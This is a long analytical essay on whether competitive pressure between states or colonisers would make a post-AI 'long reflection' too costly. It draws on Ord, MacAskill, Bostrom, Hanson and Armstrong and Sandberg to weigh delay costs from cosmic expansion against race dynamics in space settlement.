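# Competitive pressure against pausing for moral reflection after transformative AI

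## What a pause for moral reflection would stop, and what it could cost

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is valuable. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea, and Ord made it the second of three steps in a plan for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). First, humanity reduces the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin to a low level and keeps it there, which Ord calls existential security. Then it takes its time comparing possible futures, and finally it commits to one, for instance by settling other galaxies. The reflection would probably come after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, because humanity can hardly be secure while that transition is still ahead.

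Nobody has settled how long the pause should last. Ord guesses centuries or more, while MacAskill has spoken of tens of thousands of years, and once of a million. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of the idea, suggests that with AI doing much of the thinking, a few years might bring more progress than humans alone could make in a thousand. In the pause Ord intended, science and ordinary life would carry on, and people would hold back only from large, irreversible steps they were not yet confident about.

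Part of MacAskill's case for patience is that if humanity may be around for billions of years, ten thousand years of thought are like the few minutes a person spends choosing a career, and the stars will still be there afterwards. But this treats humanity as a single decision-maker. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book, Ord said that caution would not be very hard in a "single player game", but that if one country holds off, others might run ahead. He was talking about dangerous technology in general, and concluded that trying to slow it was a poor use of effort. Similarly, those who pause for moral reflection may find that those who didn't have outgrown them, overpowered them or taken the stars. The question is whether competition would make a pause too damaging for any one actor to choose.

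### Why a mistake about values could waste most of the future

The case for pausing rests on the claim that a civilisation can be rich, peaceful and contented and still miss most of what it could have achieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend this claim in *No Easy Eutopia*. They use gambles to measure how good a future is. If a fifty-fifty gamble between a best future and near-term extinction is better than getting some other future for certain, then the best futures are more than twice as good as that other future. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer, and ask what could still be wrong with it.

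A future built without enough moral reflection could go wrong in several ways. It may be far too small, because a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a civilisation confined to one solar system. It may treat digital minds as property. Or it may rest on a wrong theory of what makes a population good. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, and subtracts value if it is below. If a civilisation filled its galaxies with barely happy minds that fell below this threshold, the result would be enormously good on the total view, but on the critical-level view each new mind would make things worse.

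Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the future's value as a product of many such factors. One low score then greatly reduces the total, and so can several fairly good ones. If five factors each scored 80 per cent, for example, only about a third of the possible value would remain. History gives some support to the worry that people would not notice. Most societies since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjection of women or comparable wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. If people had settled other stars a few centuries ago, they might well have taken slavery with them.

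By Moorhouse and MacAskill's measure, many futures that seem wonderful are worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and a reader who refuses the gamble has less reason to want a pause. People may also reach a near-best future even if very few possible futures qualify. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to their essay, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. A long reflection is in effect a proposal to decide what to aim for before acting. Whether long thought would improve that decision is open to dispute. A reader commenting under *For A Deep Reflection* objects that errors accumulate in any long chain of reasoning that nobody checks against experience, and would rather have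 reflection alongside expansion. That seems sensible for steps that people can reverse, but much less so for launching a spacecraft that nobody can call back.

Reversibility matters because a mistake that people can correct later wastes only the time until they correct it. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can any longer change a distribution of power or a set of values. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which is easy to shape while hot and then sets. The blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* counts among his contentious claims that society is still plastic and that history runs from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity". If he is wrong that history becomes rigid, a pause achieves little, since later generations could repair what earlier ones got wrong. If he is right, the pause has to come before society becomes rigid, and it must not itself cause lock-in. The economist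 Robin Hanson has roughly this fear, because he thinks a regime able to enforce such a pause might never end.

### Three things that a pause could stop

A pause for moral reflection could mean a halt to AI development and economic growth, to expansion into space, or to irrevocable decisions about how people use resources. How much would be lost differs enormously among these, although writers on the subject often speak of "the pause" as though it were one policy.

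Halting AI and growth is the option with the large downside, at least if it comes early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) estimates how delay would affect the people now alive. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, could lead to medicine that stops ageing and cures most diseases. Meanwhile, about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if its launch doesn't kill everybody. The 1,400 figure assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent. When he adds the possibility that safety research lowers the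 risk over time, waiting becomes worthwhile in many cases, but usually for less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

These numbers cover only existing people. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work reached a very different result from an impersonal standpoint, which gives weight to all future generations. From that standpoint, even very long delays can be justified if they lower the risk of extinction. The numbers also apply to a delay before the medicine exists. A pause for reflection that began after AI had cured ageing would not cause those deaths, though a halt to growth would still deny people whatever else a larger economy could give them. It would also leave the country that halted with a smaller economy and weaker armed forces than a rival that kept growing.

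People on Earth would lose much less from a halt to space expansion. It would delay settlement of the cosmic commons, the stars, galaxies and other resources in space that nobody yet owns. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why settlement might happen suddenly. Small, very fast probes could carry blueprints, build settlements from local material and then make copies of themselves. A single burst of launches might eventually settle most of the places that anyone ever will. Because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, a probe with enough of a head start can pass beyond the reach of anything sent after it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the first settlements could be only years or decades away if AI brings explosive industrial growth.

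If everybody waited, some starlight would go unused and some distant galaxies would move out of reach, but by Bostrom's and Ord's estimates, a year's delay would lose no more than about a billionth of what is reachable. If only some waited, and the law gave each star to whoever arrived first, those who waited could lose nearly everything reachable. 80,000 Hours doubts that governments and companies would agree to a serious delay, since companies expect profits from space and governments fear that an adversary will dominate it. It is more hopeful about agreement on remote matters such as the ownership of other star systems. States give the distant future very little weight, so they may readily make concessions on these matters to look cooperative. Such agreement presumably becomes less likely as the probes get closer to working.

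The narrowest pause would postpone only irreversible decisions and let growth and even exploration continue. Examples of such decisions are permanently fixing the constitution of a distant settlement, converting a galaxy to one favoured kind of mind, or handing control to an AI that no one can correct. (MacAskill thinks it would be reckless simply to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it.) Someone who postpones deciding how to use a resource gives up some years of benefit from it, but rivals gain little as long as the holder can defend it. Even this pause would delay some space expansion, because launching a probe whose instructions nobody can change afterwards is itself an irreversible decision.

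### What everyone loses, and what one actor loses alone

The cost of delay can be measured in two ways, and the results can differ by many orders of magnitude. The absolute cost is the share of all reachable resources or value that humanity loses if everyone waits. The relative cost is the share of power or resources that one actor, whether a state, a company or a coalition, loses to its rivals by waiting while they do not. In a coordinated pause, all the actors who matter stop together, by agreement or under enforcement, and each bears only its part of the absolute cost. In a unilateral pause, one actor stops while its rivals carry on, and it bears the relative cost as well.

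Suppose that two equal powers could each settle half of the reachable galaxies, and that each year of waiting puts a billionth of those galaxies out of reach. If both powers wait a century, each loses a ten-millionth of its half. If only one waits, and the other's probes claim everything in that time, the one that waited loses its entire half, which is ten million times as much. This case is extreme, because it assumes that whoever claims the galaxies first keeps them and that a century is long enough to claim them all. But it shows why the small loss from waiting cannot by itself settle what a government should do.

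A relative loss can be temporary, since a country that falls behind can sometimes copy the leader, buy from it or catch up later. The loss becomes permanent if the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The leader could then forbid others to catch up and impose its own values, so a head start of a few years would end in lock-in.

Even from an impartial point of view, when one power loses galaxies to another, it matters who gains them. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that under a first-come, first-served rule, control may end up with a tiny number of people, those most willing and able to grab it. If the actors who pause are the ones who take moral doubt seriously, a unilateral pause gives control of the future to those who do not.

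### Two games

Whether rivals could pause together depends on what each wants most. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike because both can end in a race that leaves everyone worse off.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. If a pause has this structure, each side would most like to race while the other waits, followed by both waiting, both racing, and waiting alone. Promises do not help much, because a side that believed the other's promise would have even more reason to break its own. In an assurance game, the first two preferences are reversed, so each side would most like both to wait and would race only for fear that the other will. Both waiting and both racing are then stable outcomes.

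*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. If building superintelligence is likely to end in a loss of control, a state should prefer no race to winning one. But it would still fear that the other side will build superintelligence anyway and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

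Even in an assurance game, a side does better by waiting only if it is confident enough that the other will wait too. How confident it must be depends on how bad waiting alone is compared with the other outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that a side's payoff is 4 if both wait, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it waits alone. If *p* is the probability it gives to the other side waiting, then waiting is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so waiting is better only when *p* is above two thirds. If waiting alone is instead a disaster worth −10, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. Both sides still prefer that both wait, but each now has to be nearly certain that the other will, so they need some way of checking.

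The reasoning of *The Manhattan Trap* may not carry over to a pause for moral reflection. The long reflection begins once humanity is safe, so the danger that makes winning an AI race unattractive would largely have gone. An actor unsure of its own values has a reason to want everyone to think before anyone acts, but it could also claim every star within reach and think afterwards. Its doubt is a reason to delay using resources, which would lose it little, but much less of a reason to delay taking them. Claiming resources would be an assurance game only if each side saw something bad in winning, such as the risk of war, the waste of the race itself, or the loss of what other people might have taught it about how to use the resources.

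## Bostrom's and Ord's estimates of what a year of delay costs everyone

Even if every rival agreed to wait, stars would keep burning with nobody to use their energy, and each year before people settled them, lives they could have supported would not happen. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how many. His title has become the name for this loss, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use it to mean what humanity would lose by never settling space, or by settling it badly. Bostrom's paper is largely about how much worse that loss would be than a delay.

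### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumes that future machines could use the resources around one star to carry out 10⁴² operations a second, and that running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ a second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts roughly a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second.

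Bostrom also makes the estimate for biological humans, for readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer. Ten billion people around each star makes a population of 10²³, and each second of delay then loses more than ten trillion lives. He also cites a much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but it assumes that a civilisation could use all the usable energy the supercluster is losing, and nobody knows how to do that. His own figures also depend on technology that nobody has built, but he says his argument only requires the numbers to be huge.

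Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of wellbeing, should put safety ahead of speed. He concludes this even though, on this reckoning, bringing space settlement forward by a single second would do more good than nearly any charity could. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He does not spell out the calculation, but 10 million years is 1 per cent of a billion, and the galaxies should last longer than a billion years.

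### One part in five billion

Bostrom counts the use people could have made of the stars' energy during the delay, while Ord counts the galaxies that move out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the yearly loss at "about one part in five billion", and *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) explains the physics behind the figure.

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today has to cross the distance to its target plus the new space that opens up on the way. If the target is far enough away, the gap grows faster than the light can close it. Ord calculates that light leaving now could eventually reach any galaxy that is currently within 16.5 billion light years, but none beyond that. He calls this sphere the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those that astronomers can in principle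 observe. Since nothing travels faster than light, no spacecraft could reach a galaxy outside it either.

Cosmologists call the edge of this sphere the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), like Ord, puts it at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light). Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond it.

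The sphere's radius shrinks by about one light year with each year of delay. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about three times one part in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. This is about three galaxies a year. Ord gives the losses only for delays of a million years and more, but the 1,000-year figure below follows from the same rate.

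| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | about 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our own group |

These shares hardly change for slower spacecraft, down to about 2 per cent of the speed of light, but the total within reach shrinks. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as much matter. This is a reason to wait if waiting produces faster spacecraft. A design 1 per cent faster would add about 3 per cent to the reachable volume, more than a delay of 100 million years would take away.

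Ord's rate leaves out the loss that Bostrom started with, which is the starlight wasted in galaxies that people could still reach later. Ord thinks this loss is probably minor. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, while matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent. A civilisation that could tap the second source would lose only a small share of its usable energy to the starlight emitted before it arrived. It might even prefer to save its energy for a very long time, because computing takes less energy in a colder universe. In 500 billion years, in theory, the same energy could do a trillion times as much computation. Other researchers dispute that idea, and Ord presents it only as an upper bound. A civilisation that planned to wait would still have to reach the galaxies first, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have cut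 off everything outside our own small group.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) reached a similar number by a much cruder argument in *Astronomical waste*, a blog post that shares Bostrom's title. He reasoned that a universe at least 10 billion years old can hardly be losing accessible value faster than about one part in 10 billion a year. Ord's rate is twice that, so his limit can't be exactly right, but the two figures are of the same order of magnitude.

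Ord's figure could be wrong if cosmologists have misunderstood dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. He follows the standard model, in which dark energy's density never changes, and when he wrote, measurements supported that to within about 10 per cent. If the expansion will stop accelerating, no galaxy ever moves permanently out of reach, and a year of delay loses even less than he estimates. If dark energy instead grows denser as space expands, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and delay would lose much more. Ord doesn't estimate the yearly loss for that case.

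Ord and Bostrom also both leave other civilisations out of their estimates. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled part of it first. Aliens could not join a pause that all of humanity had agreed on, so if any are nearby, even that pause would make humanity lose ground to them.

### Why the enormous number cancels out

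A 1,000-year pause would put about 3,000 galaxies out of reach. By Bostrom's higher estimate, it would also mean forgoing 10³⁹ lives in the Virgo Supercluster alone. Yet those 3,000 galaxies are only 0.00002 per cent of the 20 billion in the reachable universe.

Which figure a decision should rest on depends on the options being compared. Even one second of delay looks terrible next to a charity that saves a few thousand people, but someone choosing between expanding now and expanding after a pause is comparing two options that both involve the whole reachable universe. Suppose that a good future beginning now is worth *V* and has probability *p*, and that each year of delay loses a fraction *r* of its value. Expanding now is worth *pV*. If a pause of *d* years raises the probability to *q*, expanding afterwards is worth *qV*(1 − *rd*). Waiting is therefore better whenever *q*(1 − *rd*) is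 more than *p*, however large *V* is. At Ord's rate, a pause that raises the chance of success from 80 to 81 per cent could last about 60 million years before it stopped being worthwhile.

A pause for moral reflection would mainly improve what people do with the galaxies, and the same calculation applies. Ord says that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in five billion. A pause of 1,000 years would need an improvement of 0.00002 per cent. If a moral mistake can destroy most of the future's value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, it would be surprising if 1,000 years of reflection could not produce an improvement that small.

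The bigger risk in a long coordinated pause is that something goes wrong while everybody waits. If humanity stayed in one solar system and ran a one-in-a-million risk of extinction every year, the risk over 1,000 years would be about 0.1 per cent, which is 5,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion over the same period. Ord notes that a civilisation spread over many stars and galaxies would be far harder to destroy, so settling some of them during the pause might be safer. One part in five billion is a fair estimate of the yearly loss from cosmic expansion, but that is probably a small part of the total expected loss from waiting. The risk of extinction also explains why Ord wants humanity to reach existential security before it begins the reflection.

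The case for patience also depends on caring about people in the far future as much as people today. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that moral concern for wellbeing should fall with time, partly because of equality and the special duties people have to one another. Bostrom accepts that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting. But discounting makes the early years a larger part of the total. If concern fell by only a thousandth of 1 per cent a year, each year of delay would lose about one part in 100,000 of the total value, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to roughly 1,000 years instead of millions.

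### People who would die while everyone waited

Nearly all the lives in these sums belong to people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, morality is about the people who exist now or will exist anyway, and it is no loss to anyone if a possible person is never born. Bostrom argued in the 2003 paper that, on this view, if nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people (the population at the time), which is dreadful but comparable to other great problems such as poverty and disease. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension within people's lifetimes below 1 per cent. If some people now alive might live for billions of years, they have an enormous amount to gain from settlement, provided it arrives before they die. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh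 the danger of haste against the danger that people will die of old age before settlement arrives.

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom works out this trade-off in detail and usually recommends moving fast towards advanced AI, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Much depends on how quickly people are dying during the delay. Someone with an average of 40 years left to live has about a 22 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year delay. If medicine had already raised that average to 1,400 years, the chance would be about 0.7 per cent. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now, and it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for that long.

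If a 1,000-year halt began before AI had produced life-extending medicine, everyone alive today would probably die before it ended, even though humanity would lose only 0.00002 per cent of the reachable galaxies. If it began afterwards, about half of them would live to see the end. How much the other half missed would depend on how much galaxies can improve a life that is already long and comfortable. Bostrom raised this question in 2003, noting that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, though he added that future technology might offer better ways to turn resources into wellbeing.

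The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for rushing ahead with AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had warned in a preface that the paper left out the impersonal perspective and could not by itself show which timing would be best. The person-affecting calculations may still be a better guide to what governments and companies will do, because the people who run them are alive now and will not be alive for long. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles on AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Voters would also disagree, because in Bostrom's models people who are old, ill or poor gain most from an early launch, while the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting.

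### One owner or many

Both yearly estimates treat the reachable universe as though it had a single owner who loses a small fraction of it by waiting and keeps the rest. Neither estimate covers who would hold the galaxies afterwards. *Beyond Existential Risk*, another Forethought essay, argues that the distribution of power, along with values and institutions, might be locked in during the coming century and could still affect the future on astronomical timescales.

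At Ord's rate, humanity would lose 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies if everyone waited together for 50 million years. If one power paused alone for a single year and lost 1 per cent of the galaxies to a rival who made nothing good of them, the damage would be just as great. How large a share a lone power would lose depends on how fast the others move, which is the subject of Hanson's model of a race for unclaimed stars.

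In his 2026 paper, Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over the timing of superintelligence. He finds a unilateral pause relatively attractive when the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, and he estimates current leads at a few months. An international agreement could last much longer, but he worries that it might never end, since each new generation of decision-makers could find its own reasons to put off the launch. He thinks competition would probably prevent that. The danger is greater with one dominant actor, or with an international body that has wide discretion over timing, which are also the arrangements where each participant would lose least by waiting.

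## Hanson's model of a race for unclaimed stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, although the Milky Way is old enough for a civilisation to have spread across it. He assumed that colonists would want many different things. Most earlier writers had guessed at what advanced beings would want, with some picturing life that fills every available niche and others picturing peaceful societies that had lost interest in growth. Hanson instead asked which colonists would be at the front after a very long period of expansion, and concluded that it would be those who spread fastest, whatever else they cared about. If he is right, a civilisation that stops to reflect may later find that those least inclined to stop have already claimed the stars.

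### Seeds and oases

In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", which could be a star or any other concentration of resources. It builds an economy out of local material, and the colony eventually spends what it has on launching more seeds. Many of these break down or hit something on the way. An empty oasis belongs to the first seed that lands there, a rule known as first possession. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce any other rule, since it would be hard to police seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

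He also assumes that colonists differ in how they expand, that they pass their habits on to the colonies they found, and that nobody at home can direct them. Over enough generations, something like natural selection then takes place. Let *R* be the resources a colony has when it launches, *C* the cost of one seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. The colony launches *R*/*C* seeds. At the front, where every oasis is still empty, the number that go on to found new colonies is on average

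*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

A colony can give up some of this growth for speed. If it launches sooner, it has fewer resources to launch with. If its seeds fly faster, each one takes more resources, and if they fly farther before stopping, fewer survive.

Suppose each colony at the front founds two more. A colony that launched slightly earlier, and founded only slightly more than one, would still leave descendants, and they would be slightly ahead of everyone else. After many generations, they would make up the front. This can repeat until *G* falls to 1, when going any faster would mean dying out. At a stable front, then, only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another colony. If a colony turns everything it has into a million seeds, 999,999 of them are wasted.

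Frontier colonies would also spend vastly more resources on a seed if that made it tougher. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year travelled, and a trillion ordinary seeds have to set out for one to survive, then a million seeds twice as tough would do just as well. Each tough seed is therefore worth building even if it takes nearly a million times the resources of an ordinary one.

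### What the front leaves behind

Hanson compares the front to a wildfire, which burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry use only what allows fast growth. Capturing most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass would probably take too long to interest them. He suggests that such a wave could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left it looking as empty as it does.

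Hanson never estimates what fraction of the stars' resources a race would destroy. His results are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth and with a loss of nearly everything, so despite its title, the paper does not show that most would be lost. The model gives a reason to think that fast expanders would end up in front, but by itself it is little help in estimating how much would be left for anyone else.

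In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter, Hanson returns to the regions behind the front. He expects frontier life to be as hard as life is for most wild plants and animals, with very little to spare for luxuries. But a colony can leave a few colonists behind to settle down, and this slows expansion so little that selection works against it only weakly. Even a moderately developed settlement could then defend itself, because sending an invasion force between stars would take more resources than the settlement is worth. The settlers whom the passing front happened to leave in a region would own it for a long time afterwards. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that these assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

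Settled regions are worse for latecomers than burnt ones. Latecomers could still use the trunks left by the wildfire, but settled regions have owners whom they can't profitably dislodge and may be unable to go round. In the 1998 paper, Hanson points out that a second wave moving at less than 79 per cent of the speed of the first would cover less than half the volume.

### When the race would begin

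Hanson finds that colonists at the front should not launch seeds until their local economy has started to slow down. While it is growing fast, staying a little longer increases the number of seeds they can send by more than enough to make up for the delay. He thinks the same may be true of our own solar system, to the extent that the first colonists behave like later ones at the front. If so, a civilisation could hold back its probes during a period of rapid growth without losing ground, since even a ruthless expander would wait, but it would still fall behind if it held back its growth.

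How long the free period lasts depends on how soon growth runs into limits. In his chapter, Hanson suggests, based on the pattern of earlier economic transitions, that the economy might begin doubling every two weeks sometime this century. At that rate, it would grow a trillionfold in about a year and a half if nothing stopped it. Launching would then become worthwhile before decades of moral reflection could be completed.

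The end of rapid growth is also when a launch becomes hard to undo. While the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced pursuers may overrun anyone who leaves early. Once growth slows, those who left first stay ahead, and threats or rewards from home no longer reach them in time to matter. Hanson concludes that whether humanity's descendants race at all depends on how well they coordinate at this point. A coordinated pause would have to be in place before growth slows and hold just as launching becomes attractive.

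### Whether pure expanders would win

Selection at the front need not favour a civilisation that wants only to spread over one that wants to fill galaxies with people leading happy lives. The second can do exactly what the first does until there is nothing left to claim, and only then turn to what it cares about. Its probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but they would already be carrying an artificial intelligence, maps of the sky and the designs for an entire industry, so the extra data would add almost no weight. If it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of 10 billion light years, which would matter far less than random differences in the distances between stars.

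Cosmic expansion also limits selection, because it puts all but a finite number of galaxies out of reach and so ends the race. In an infinite universe, even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. Selection needs variation as well. Living things make copying errors in every generation, but machines can compare several copies of their instructions and correct the mistakes, so a civilisation's values might survive a very long journey unchanged.

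I find no good reason in the model to think pure expanders would have more than a slight advantage over anyone who raced equally hard.

 

That conclusion is of little help to a civilisation that waits, because the patient civilisation in this argument keeps up only by racing to claim stars and delays only their use. Staying at home for a century would leave it about a hundred light years behind, which is 10,000 times the handicap from carrying the extra instructions. Similarly, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, an essay about competition between humans and AI, argues that people who hold most of the world's resources can expect to keep their share if they are able to copy whatever strategy their rivals use, which anyone who pauses unilaterally chooses not to do.

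### One jump to every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) challenge a different part of the model. Hanson's colonists move in short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation could skip nearly all of those generations by launching directly from home to distant galaxies.

In their plan, machines first take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors around the Sun. Each new collector supplies energy for taking apart more of the planet, so the work speeds up and takes about 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. In the version that gives the paper its title, the self-copying part of each probe weighs 30 grams, but the fusion rocket that slows it down brings the total to 15 tonnes. Sending two of these probes at 80 per cent of light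 speed to each of some 760 million galaxies would use six hours of the Sun's output. On arrival, a probe builds another swarm and sends copies of itself to the stars of that galaxy. Nearly every star can be reached within two or three generations of probes.

With so few generations, colonists have little opportunity to evolve into something that cares only about speed. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that their kind of expansion does not tend to waste resources and would be easier for the original civilisation to control.

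Who is right depends largely on how far a probe can travel without stopping. Hanson's chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one trip. Armstrong and Sandberg think one can, but they name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. With ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, it would be difficult to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. The probes' mass also matters. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would need roughly 750 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, depending on the type of rocket. That is still brief on a galactic timescale, but it would give a rival plenty of time to notice and respond.

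If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, less goes to waste, but anyone who pauses alone is in more danger. A rival could build the swarm and finish launching within a human lifetime. The rival would not have to be a great power, because as a civilisation's energy supply grows, smaller groups come closer to being able to do this alone. Some of these groups might want to spread their religion or their idea of a good life, and others might just want to escape whoever is in charge.

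Armstrong and Sandberg also explain why a civilisation with no use for the galaxies might take them anyway. It may be happy for them to stay empty, but it cannot be sure that others will leave them alone, and it knows that the others have the same worry about it. Since launching takes so few resources, the safest course for each is to get there first. Their argument is about alien civilisations, but rival states on Earth could reason the same way. The situation has the structure of an assurance game in which neither side can check on the other.

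### A contest for one galaxy

A small model shows how the losses from racing compare with the losses from waiting alone. Economists use models of this type for lobbying and other contests where each side's share of the prize depends on its share of the spending. Two players, A and B, each own half of one galaxy, and nobody owns a second one. Each player can burn some of its resources, *c*A or *c*B, to get more of the second galaxy. A ends up with

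*U* = (0.5 − *c*A) + *c*A / (*c*A + *c*B)

The first part is what A has left of its own half, and the second is its share of the new galaxy. A should keep spending until an extra unit gains it only one unit of the new galaxy. The return on an extra unit is *c*B / (*c*A + *c*B)². The players are in identical positions, so both spend the same amount *c*, and the return becomes 1/(4*c*), which equals 1 when *c* is 0.25. Each player therefore spends half of what it owned, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.75. Together they destroy a quarter of the two galaxies. This is rent dissipation, the loss of a resource's value through what competitors spend racing to claim it.

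The same arithmetic extends to players who wait. If both agree to split the second galaxy without a race, each ends with 1. If only B races, it can take the whole second galaxy while spending almost nothing.

| | A ends with | B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait and share | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| A waits alone | 0.5 | almost 1.5 | almost 2 |

These payoffs make the contest a prisoner's dilemma, so each player would need to expect some penalty for breaking an agreement to share.

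Waiting while B goes ahead is the worst outcome for A, but it wastes almost nothing, because B has no competition. How bad it is for A depends on how A values a galaxy in B's hands. If that value is a fraction *w* of the value of a galaxy in A's own hands, the race is worth 0.75 + 0.75*w* to A and standing aside is worth 0.5 + 1.5*w*, so standing aside is better whenever *w* is above a third. A power that merely disagreed with its rival about some moral questions might do better to let it have the galaxy than to use up half its own resources competing for it, though this clearly wouldn't hold for a power that expected its rival to fill the galaxy with suffering.

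The result also depends on the number of players and the size of the prize. If ten players each owned a tenth of the first galaxy, each would burn 0.09 and end with 0.11. A player that stayed out would keep its 0.1 and so give up only 0.01, because the others would burn nearly as much as they gained. But a real race would start with players who own parts of one solar system and are competing for billions of galaxies. Even if they burned everything they had, the loss would be trivial next to the prize, and a player that stayed out would miss almost all of that prize. Waste would become large on a cosmic scale only if colonists kept burning what they had won in order to win more, as they do in Hanson's model.

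The formula's most doubtful assumption is that using more resources always wins a larger share. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) describes a case where something like this could be true. If both sides' probes already travel at the highest possible speed, a side might send extra ones in the hope that one gets through when the rival's fail. Making each probe with fewer resources would not prevent waste in that case, since each side could send more of them. Outside such cases, Sandberg doubts that a race would use up a significant part of the universe, because near the speed of light even a small gain in speed takes a lot more energy.

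### Which targets a pause puts at risk

The kinetic energy of a probe with mass *m* is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is now the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 99 per cent of light speed γ is about 7.1, and at 99.5 per cent it is about 10, so the faster probe needs about 48 per cent more kinetic energy. It arrives about 5,000 years earlier over a distance of a million light years, but only about five years earlier over 1,000 light years.

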